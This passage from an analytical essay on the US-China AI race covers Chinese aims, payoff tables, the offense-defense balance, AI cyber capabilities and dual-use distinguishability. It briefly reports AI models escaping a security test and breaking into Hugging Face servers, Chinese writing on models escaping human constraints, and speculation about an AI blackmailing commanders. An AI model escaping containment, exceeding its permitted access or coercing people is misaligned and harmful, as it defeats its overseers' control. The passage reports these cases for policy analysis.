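These figures make an all-out Chinese bid for superintelligence unlikely for now, but they don't show that China wouldn't attempt one if it could. Export controls explain much of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse because Chinese demand is growing exponentially. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the Chinese pattern to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's policy. That seems right, but it leaves open what China would do with more chips.

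A small Chinese AI programme is weak evidence of modest aims, because an ambitious China short of chips would probably have one too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China's aims are modest. Suppose also that the chance of a small programme is 95% if China's aims are modest and 90% if China is ambitious but short of chips. Seeing a small programme should then raise the observer's estimate only to 51%.

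How China divides its chips is more revealing. A government set on superintelligence would have reason to gather them in one or two laboratories, while one that wanted AI throughout the economy would let many companies have them. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a wide range of users. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan really had so many, Beijing was not saving them for a national project. If a modest China would spread its chips this widely 80% of the time and an ambitious one 30% of the time, the observer should raise the probability that China is modest from 50% to about 73%.

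The numbers are only illustrative, and the spread could have another explanation. An ambitious government might back several competing laboratories because it did not know which would succeed. The United States also has several, and observers do not take this as evidence that its aims are modest.

The clearest test would be whether the share of computing capacity used to train the most advanced models rose as the chip shortage eased. Suppose Chinese developers now use a fifth of their rented capacity, or 200,000 H100 equivalents, for this training. If they used 560,000 at the end of 2027, that would still be a fifth, and the increase would not be informative because every use of AI would have grown at the same rate. A rise to half, or 1.4 million, would suggest that scarcity had been holding back a much larger ambition. If the new chips went mostly to factories and chatbots, Chan's reading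 would look much more plausible. Domestic chips would make a better test than rented ones because Beijing has more control over them.

Secrecy would be another sign of a bid for decisive advantage. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes sense for winning customers but not for monopolising superintelligence. But publishing also suits a country that is behind and has little to hide. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept publishing its best model, that would be much stronger evidence against such a bid. If it stopped, the evidence would be ambiguous, because it might have commercial reasons.

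Even with plenty of chips, China might hold back because its leaders did not believe superintelligence was close, rather than because their aims were modest. An observer could tell which only by seeing what China did after its leaders began to take superintelligence seriously. In November 2026 there was a sign that some of them had.

### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication, according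 to jacquesthibs. Some Chinese readers interpret 智能爆发, the phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

Qing Yuan gives the warning only a sentence or two in a long essay, and spends more time on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and the gap between rich and developing countries. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and excluding the developing world, and thinks this has destroyed trust between the major powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay's proposals are that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and keep AI under human control. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and wants room for industry to experiment.

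A similar mixture appeared on the journal's website in July, after OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (2026) treats loss of control as a real danger but insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. Zhong also blames the incident on an American approach that leaves too much to the market.

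China's concern about losing control of AI seems to be at least partly sincere, and not only a debating point against Washington. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried a conversation between a *People's Daily* commentator and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the words "Better slow than sorry". Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need also gives the Party a reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

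But fear of losing control of AI is weak evidence of whether China would settle for parity with the United States, because an expansionist state would not want to lose control of its AI either. A state that is behind also gains from any international rule that slows the leader, whatever its own motives. Qing Yuan also praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to set up in Shanghai in 2026, and Beijing plainly hopes to influence the rules.

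The essay matters more for the shared danger, d in the earlier payoff table, because Chinese leaders who took that danger seriously would have a reason for restraint whatever their aims. But one essay is weak evidence, since it may express only the journal's view and the government has not published a matching policy. Delays or restrictions imposed by Beijing on its own companies' work on self-improving AI would be much stronger evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously.

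### The same tests for the United States

Kang and colleagues judge China by what it tells its own people. By that method, the United States appears to want superiority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China trails "substantially" and that Washington wants to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has called the competition an arms race that the country cannot lose. In September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi, Trump refused to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. He also opposed combining the two countries' efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

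Anyone who dismisses Chinese speeches as propaganda but takes American ones at face value, or the reverse, needs to justify the difference. American officials, like Chinese ones, also speak to an audience at home. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, observes that the Trump administration often cites the race as a reason for more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies. Officials may therefore exaggerate how much Washington cares about staying ahead of Beijing in particular. Experts outside government use similar language. At a congressional hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch predicted that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century".

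American spending is easier to interpret than Chinese spending in one respect, because the United States has no comparable shortage of chips. Chan cites estimates that American companies will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027. But this is private money, so it is mainly evidence of what the companies want. Edelman points out that some of the companies name AGI or superintelligence in their founding documents as their reason for existing. The American effort, the largest in the world, did not need a state plan for superintelligence.

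Company leaders' statements do not all suggest an aim of dominance, either. In September the heads of several of the largest American technology companies agreed that AI development should slow down. Their motives may be mixed, since regulation can be harder on smaller competitors, and Amodei would slow down only as far as the US lead over China allowed. Even so, some American companies asked for restraint that the US president rejected. In China, companies talked more eagerly about self-improving AI than the government did.

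Trump's September remarks are hard to reconcile with those of a security seeker. A state that wanted only safety could slow down with the least risk when it was well ahead, but Trump gave the lead as a reason not to. His remarks could also reflect doubt about the danger rather than ambition, since he compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia. In the payoff table, someone who thinks d is close to zero will race even if he would gladly live with a restrained China. By November Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi, so his offhand answer to reporters in September may not reveal a settled aim.

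Washington's behavior as its lead changes would be better evidence of its aims. If fear of China drives American policy, the government should be more willing to accept limits as its lead widens and less willing as it narrows. If it wants superiority for its own sake, it will hold on to a wider lead and keep racing. For now, the evidence that the United States is a security seeker in AI is weaker than the evidence that China is one, because American officials openly say they want to stay ahead, though China has less opportunity to show what it would do with a lead.

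### Why aims differ by issue and change with power

Whether a state is a security seeker may depend on the issue. In trade, both countries can gain, and a Chinese company that wins foreign customers does not necessarily make anyone less safe. But dependence can build gradually, as Edelman says it did with foreign-made equipment for 5G, the latest mobile networks. The Taiwan conflict is over who governs a territory, so one side can succeed only if the other fails. In AI, a state's aims depend on what its leaders expect the technology to do, and those expectations may change within months.

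China could want to change the status quo over Taiwan and win a large share of the world market for AI without wanting to be first to superintelligence. The United States could be satisfied with the world's borders and still insist on superiority in AI. Anyone who inferred China's aims only from its conduct in the Taiwan Strait might therefore badly misjudge its AI programme.

A limited territorial aim can produce an open-ended demand for better AI on both sides. If Beijing is determined to take Taiwan, it will value any military AI that could keep American forces away, even if it wants nothing beyond the island. An American planner who expects a war over Taiwan will treat Chinese progress in AI as a threat for the same reason.

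A state's aims may also depend on its power. Doshi's three phases follow changes in how Chinese leaders judged American strength, while Kang and colleagues describe aims that have hardly changed. Both could be right if China's goals stayed the same while its means grew, as ChinaMed allows. But success may also enlarge a state's goals, as Van Evera warned. China's aims with a tenth of the world's AI computing power are therefore a poor guide to what it would want with half. Likewise, the United States talks about dominance while it is ahead, and might view parity more favorably if it fell behind.

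The probability p in the payoff tables should therefore refer to a particular issue at a particular time. A sound estimate made in 2026 that China would accept parity in AI could be out of date by 2028.

### What follows if China is racing, and if it is not

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has tried to plan for this uncertainty. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing to build the most advanced models or mostly spreading and imitating existing ones. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, each with its own American policy.

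| World | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, and perhaps seek a fragile agreement on mutual restraint | Protect the lead, develop at a measured pace, and hold back alone if safety needs time |
| Superintelligence is achievable and easy to copy | Stay at the frontier while strengthening defences; a deal with China is more viable | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret |
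| AI levels off and is hard to copy | Prepare for a long contest in research and adoption | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| AI levels off and is easy to copy | Compete to spread American systems abroad; export controls help less | Treat AI like earlier technologies such as 5G, where deployment matters most |

Whether China is racing matters most in the top row. The United States might need a crash programme if China is racing, but otherwise the programme would waste money, leave less time for safety and alarm Beijing.

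A government does not need to be sure whether its rival is racing before it chooses a policy. Suppose the United States would lose 6 points by developing at a measured pace while China races, and 2 points by running a crash programme while China holds back. If r is the probability that China is racing, the crash programme is the better choice when 6r is greater than 2(1 − r), which means r is above 25%. If the programme would also provoke China into racing, the loss from starting one needlessly might rise from 2 points to 6, and the threshold would rise to 50%. So two officials who agree about what China is doing now could disagree about policy because only one of them expects China to react to a crash programme.

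Sullivan and Feldman ask whether China is racing, but the answer would not reveal China's motive. A frightened China might race to avoid domination, while an expansionist China might hold back, let the Americans pay for the research and then undersell them. Washington could therefore know for certain that China was racing and still not know whether reassurance would help.

The evidence from Chinese plans and computing power fits the right-hand column better, at least for the Chinese government. Sullivan and Feldman think partial investment is also possible, and that it improves China's chances of following closely or unexpectedly catching up. They also think China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence and others could not easily copy it. A forecast that China is not racing could therefore be correct until then and fail when it mattered most.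 They advise the US government to prefer reversible policies and to have intelligence agencies watch for shifts in Chinese investment.

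## Whether advanced AI favours attack, and whether defensive programmes can be recognised

Two governments that read each other's aims correctly could still endanger each other if the technology gave them no safe way to protect themselves. Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense–defense balance and distinguishability. The offense–defense balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell a defensive or civilian programme from an offensive one. A state can make itself safe without frightening anyone if defence is cheap and easy to recognise. But if attack is easier, or attack and defence look alike, even a peaceful state's precautions will alarm its rival.

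### Jervis's four combinations

The offense–defense balance covers two separate questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough and one side adds $1 billion, the other replies with $500 million, the first side then adds $250 million, and the race dies out after about $2 billion in combined spending. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each reply is bigger than the last and the race does not end on its own.

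The other question is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. In 1914, the belief that striking first would bring a major advantage applied to war on land. Fleets had no such reason to hurry, because submarines, mines and coastal guns protected ships in harbour. When war came, the armies rushed to attack each other while the navies prepared to defend themselves.

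In the payoff table from the first section, a state that restrained itself while its rival raced got S = 0. If AI makes attack so easy that this state could lose its independence, S might fall to −3:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

By the formula in the first section, the trust threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.8:

p* = (1 + 3) / ((3 − 2) + (1 + 3)) = 0.8

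A government that is 70% sure its rival seeks only security would show restraint in the first case and race in the second, although nothing about the rival has changed. Jervis gives the example of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. As an island, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria could not wait because it had strong neighbours on every side, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

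Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive programmes look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and crises reward whoever strikes first | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive programmes look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

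Robert Jervis thought that for most of history defence had the advantage, but states struggled to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Europe before 1914 came close to a more dangerous situation, in which attack has the advantage and the two are just as hard to tell apart, but only because its leaders wrongly believed that their weapons favoured attack. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage.

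AI mostly belongs in the top row, because the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it, and the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. The column is harder to choose, because AI has many uses and may favour attack in some and defence in others. If superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a bid for it would belong in the top left, since the only sure protection would be to build it first.

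Not everyone agrees that the left-hand column, where attack has the advantage, is worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when the balance is in between, because they must arm heavily to deter attack and any war is large. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but also smaller, quicker and cheaper. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) suggests that easy attack might even make cautious leaders less willing to start a war, because they could be less sure of the result. These arguments are not very reassuring about the United States and China, since even a quick war between nuclear powers could be ruinous.

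### What happens as both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attacker and defender both invest more in what they already do, whereas most discussions of the balance focus on which side a new weapon helps. They find that these increases tend to favour attack at first and defence later. Their approach is useful for thinking about AI, which increases both sides' capacity to find software flaws and field drones.

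In a ground invasion, the attacker needs far more troops than the defender at the point where it tries to break through. An old rule of thumb is three to one. When both armies are small, the defender is spread thin along the front and the attacker can mass its troops at one weak point. As the armies grow, the defender fills in the front, and the attacker runs out of room to add more troops there. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have defended itself much better.

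Software works in a similar way. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability a. On average, the attacker finds 100a flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − a of those, which leaves the attacker with 100a(1 − a) flaws that the defender does not know about.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (a) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender missed among them |
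|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |

AI that keeps improving could make computer systems less secure before it makes them more secure. The defender is most exposed halfway through this improvement. It is fairly safe at first because the attacker finds so few flaws, and again at the end because the defender has found nearly all of them itself.

This assumes that both sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 90% of them and the defender 50%, the attacker holds 45 flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If the attacker finds 50% and the defender 90%, the attacker holds only 5. Better AI therefore helps a country in both attack and defence, so its rival cannot tell from the investment alone which of the two it wanted.

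The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do so all the time. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The model also counts flaws rather than break-ins, although one flaw may be enough to break in. Even if both sides found 99% of the flaws, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of holding at least one that the defender had missed.

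Slow patching matters most, because finding a flaw does not repair it. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the attacker has 100a(1 − a/2) usable flaws, or 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 for the three values of a in the table. The later shift towards defence disappears. In this simple model, better tools for finding flaws always help the attacker if defenders repair in time no more than half of the flaws they find.

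*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about where a defender should spend its money. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all extra money into faster response rather than finding more flaws. Its total cost is then 4.10 in the model's own units, compared with 6.57 for a defender that can only invest in finding flaws. When attacks cost somewhat more, it should invest in both.

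*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies spend money on defence. Large technology companies may do so, but many other organisations, such as small companies running old software, may not, even as AI makes their attackers more capable.

Speed can have an even larger effect than the number of flaws. An attacker might have to get past ten layers of defence, each of which takes as long to overcome as the defender takes, on average, to detect an intruder. If detection is equally likely at any moment, the attacker has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through undetected. If AI makes the attacker twice as fast, the chance rises to about one in 150. The defender would need twenty layers to restore the original odds.

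*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds this kind of sensitivity in its model, but says it is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Defenders can slow attacks down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

Early measurements of the balance could also mislead. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps an attacker and a defender. In its model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect appears only once the defender depends on AI, so a test carried out before then would miss it.

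### The cyber evidence of 2026

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

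This is strong evidence that AI has made skilled attacks much cheaper, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether AI favours attack over defence. A better test would have one model repair and monitor the network while another tried to break in. The low price could also help defenders, since a company could pay for the same attack on its own network and fix the weaknesses it found.

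Epoch AI, a research group, examined an earlier jump in AI cyber capabilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026. Two months before, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them.

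The difference matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about finding flaws. An AI system that is better at exploiting flaws can turn a publicly known one into a working attack sooner, which threatens everyone who has not yet installed the patch. If Epoch AI is right, the first big gains were in exploitation, where slow patching does the most harm.

The case of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, turned out better. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit the language and reported two critical flaws, and its developers released emergency repairs on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would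 move faster than the repairs. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had yet reported mass exploitation.

Here AI helped the defenders first, and the best-prepared organisations could protect themselves by closing parts of their sites. But five days is a short time, and most flaws attract less attention than this famous one. The owners of small websites are also often the last to repair them.

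This evidence suggests that AI now favours attack against organisations that are slow to repair their systems, but it is unclear whether attack or defence has the advantage when repairs are quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive research can shift the balance unpredictably, since tools that detect flaws may also help attackers find them. Both the United States and China have many organisations that are slow to make repairs, so each has reason to fear the other's progress.

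### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

A cyberattack can do great damage, but it is unlikely to conquer a country. The worst fears about an AI race assume that the winner could also escape nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues that the winner could not, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

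Fearon points out that North Korea is tiny and poor compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country with advanced AI could have a far bigger economy and a far better army than a nuclear-armed rival and still face the same problem. To escape it, the country would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before they were used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets, and he thinks both are very unlikely.

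A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of people and machines would have to do their part correctly, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys and by moving its weapons at random, since no AI, however intelligent, could predict random movements.

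If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each weapon.

Missile defence faces similar difficulties, and nuclear weapons can also be delivered by other means. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a desperate government could smuggle in small nuclear weapons the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range, self-steering nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

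Other writers expect much more from AI. Drexel writes in *Promethean Rivalry* that military AI could change warfare more fundamentally than nuclear weapons have. In another essay in the collection, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts think AGI might provide: attacks that nobody can defend against, near-perfect protection from nuclear strikes, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate a rival's political system. An AI that combined data from many sensors might track submarines that are now almost impossible to find.

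The strongest argument against Fearon is that an AI that got into the command system might disable the whole arsenal at once. The attack would then not have to succeed against each weapon separately, as the calculation above assumes. Fearon replies that states can cut these systems off from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and that the effect of an attack would be temporary. He admits that he has no good answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, although an AI that capable might create bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

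His case is persuasive while the lead in AI is a matter of months, because the other side would have time to hide its weapons better or build new ones. It is less persuasive if AI improves far faster than governments can rebuild their forces, because even a few months might then be a long lead in military terms.

If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would harm a nuclear power much less than many people fear. In the payoff table, S would be closer to 0 than to −3, and the trust threshold would be closer to 0.5 than to 0.8. Winning would also be worth less, since the winner would still have to fear its rival's nuclear weapons. The argument for racing in the fourth section, where racing alone was worth 4, assumes the opposite.

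But a deterrent may survive only because its owner has built more weapons, given its commanders less time to decide, or hidden bombs in dangerous places. Fearon accepts that such a new arms race could be risky and expensive. AI could set off that race even if it only improved the odds that a first strike would succeed.

Nuclear weapons also do little to settle disputes over less vital interests. Fearon worries that China could use AI to aim its missiles better and disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In conventional war generally, he guesses that AI will favour defence, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. He also thinks that if each side feared the other had hacked its computers, neither would trust its own complicated war plans, and both might become more cautious. But if only one side could hack the other, its attack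 would be much more likely to succeed.

### Measuring the balance, and believing in it

The offence-defence balance may be impossible to measure well enough to guide policy. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* answers critics who say it has no agreed definition and nobody can measure it. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one.

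This measure works reasonably well for land warfare but is harder to apply to AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change with the amount both sides spend, so a figure from 2026 might be wrong by 2028. A cyberattack also involves no territory to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean the temptation to attack, how much each side spends, the damage done, or how difficult an attack is. A change in technology could make attacks more common but less harmful, so whether it favoured attack would depend on the definition. The paper concludes that working out which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim should be to help defence in either case.

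That is sensible advice for someone designing security software, but a government deciding whether to trust its rival cannot avoid the question as easily, because it has to judge what would happen if it fell behind. It will act on a belief about the balance between attack and defence even if it has no good way to measure it.

Such beliefs have been badly wrong before. Jervis traces the faith in attack in 1914 to Bismarck's quick victories over forty years earlier. After the trench warfare of the First World War, Britain and France expected defence to keep dominating and thought a relaxed military posture was safe, while Germany was working out how to break through with tanks and aircraft. Both times, leaders assumed that the next war would resemble the last one. People who see AI break into one simulated network after another could make a similar mistake if they conclude that it will soon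 be able to disarm a nuclear power.

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than how close AGI really is. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government might attack if it thought its rival would soon be capable of one. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that such a government might feel it had to strike first. Sabotage deterrence would also depend on uncertain judgements about a rival's progress.

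In the payoff table, two security seekers that were each 70% sure of the other would both race if they misjudged the technology and believed that S was −3, even though they had judged each other fairly well.

Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war. The US government could take this advice, but AI companies would find it harder, because bold predictions attract investors. Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who wrote the collection's opening essay, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because both sides would know better where they stood. Openness would help if the facts were reassuring, but showing a rival what one's AI can do might also frighten it.

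### Telling military AI from civilian AI

A peaceful state could still reassure its rival if its programme looked different from an aggressor's. Jervis argues that when such programmes can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour starts to build weapons for attack, and agree to ban those weapons while keeping the ones they need for defence.

At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, diplomats argued about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belonged in one category or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Forts, for example, are defensive, but they can still support aggression.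 Hitler built them to hold off France while he moved against countries to the east.

Even a peaceful state may want weapons that look offensive, because it may have to retake lost territory or protect a distant ally. After the United States took the Philippines, an American fleet strong enough to defend the islands could also threaten Japan, and a Japanese fleet strong enough to protect Japan could threaten the islands. American forces that could defend Taiwan create much the same problem for China today, and AI that makes those forces more effective will make it worse.

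The two countries temporarily eased the problem with a treaty in 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The treaty limited things that each side could count or see, such as ships and fortifications.

AI is much harder to inspect. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states can sometimes agree to limit the military ones. They explain this by two properties of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, and a close look reveals many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

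In a later essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone", where both problems are severe. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI inspectors might have to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. That could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

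AI can also make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. A warship has living quarters for its crew, but a cargo ship steered by AI could carry missiles and look much like any other cargo ship. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, soldiers quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. AI could make such conversions even faster, because much of the work would be changing software.

Some defensive measures are still fairly easy to recognise. Mueller notes that many ways to make a country's AI industry more resilient, such as keeping spare capacity, add little to its power to attack. The same is true of repairing one's own software and disconnecting power stations from outside networks. An aggressor would want these protections too, so they do not prove that a state is peaceful, but they alarm a rival less than a team of AI agents looking for flaws in foreign software.

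Jervis explains that when two nuclear states keep the peace by each being able to destroy the other's cities, a system that protects one side's cities is offensive, because it would let that side attack without fear of retaliation. Weapons that hunt missile submarines are offensive for the same reason. An American AI system that shot down missiles or tracked submarines would therefore alarm Beijing, even if Washington wanted it only for protection.

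### Chinese companies and the Chinese military

How suspicious a technology looks also depends on who owns it. Chips are as useful to an army in Taiwan as in China, but Taiwan's lead in making them worries Washington far less than China's progress does. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, explains this by considering, along with the technology's own features, how far a country's private companies have to serve the state and how closely its civilian industry works with the armed forces. If both ties are strong, foreigners will tend to assume that the army can use whatever a company has.

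Kot tests the idea on American export controls. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and even sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it hardly mattered to Washington who in China used American technology. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, the United States banned arms sales but kept selling dual-use goods to civilian buyers. From 1996 American companies could sell Chinese civilians computers without a licence that were more than three times as powerful as those they could sell the Chinese military without one. China was also giving private companies more freedom, which made it seem workable to separate civilian from military buyers. As late as 2020, about 98% of the $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use exports to China went without a licence.

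Under Xi Jinping, China has pushed companies and the armed forces closer together through a policy called military-civil fusion. The 2017 national AI plan made this one of its main tasks and called for technology to flow in both directions. The United States responded by adding more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number listed for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712. These made up about two-thirds of all Chinese additions.

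By October 2022, the US government had largely given up trying to separate civilian customers in China from military ones. Its new chip controls applied to the whole country and covered ordinary commercial products as well as those made for military use, so a Chinese company with no military customers faced many of the same restrictions as one that supplied the army.

This history fits the theory, but other explanations fit it too. Washington first listed Huawei, the most prominent Chinese company on the list, mainly for breaking sanctions on Iran, and the listing was also useful in trade negotiations. Growing fear of China could also have made American officials see military ties everywhere, in which case suspicion caused the apparent lack of distinguishability, not the reverse. Kot acknowledges that one case cannot prove the theory and that distinguishability matters only when two countries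 already see each other as rivals. The change from the 1980s to the 1990s supports the second point, because Washington began to care who was buying only after relations with the Chinese military soured.

American officials have also made mistakes, or at least failed to defend their judgements. The Defense Department removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from its list of Chinese military companies after they took legal action. Some analysts think it did so to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies were innocent or the evidence was too sensitive to show.

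China has the same difficulty with the United States. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are even more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese defence innovation. Chinese strategists have seen the American system as both a threat and a model to copy since the late 1990s. An official in Beijing who sees American AI companies working with the Pentagon has good reason to treat their best models as military assets, just as Americans treat DeepSeek's.

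### Could governments make the difference visible?

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could choose to make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos, so that they would survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. This made the two easy for foreign observers to tell apart, although neither country did it for that reason.

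Governments could deliberately make military AI easier to identify by running it on separate networks and special chips, or by building in digital marks that inspectors could check. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a small group of leading states and companies could set standards for this, and that companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

The proposal would work best for drones, ships and missiles, where a government wants its rival to know what it has. It would do less to prevent cheating. A mark can show that a system is military, but a state planning a surprise would leave it off, so an unmarked system is not necessarily civilian. Jervis observed that weapons which depend on surprise are nearly always offensive.

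Distinguishing marks would not help much with the most advanced general models either. A model trained on civilian chips, entirely for civilian customers, would still be able to break into a foreign network or speed up weapons research. If such a model began to improve itself rapidly, a rival would fear it whatever its owner intended.

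## Whether a state can show that it wants only security

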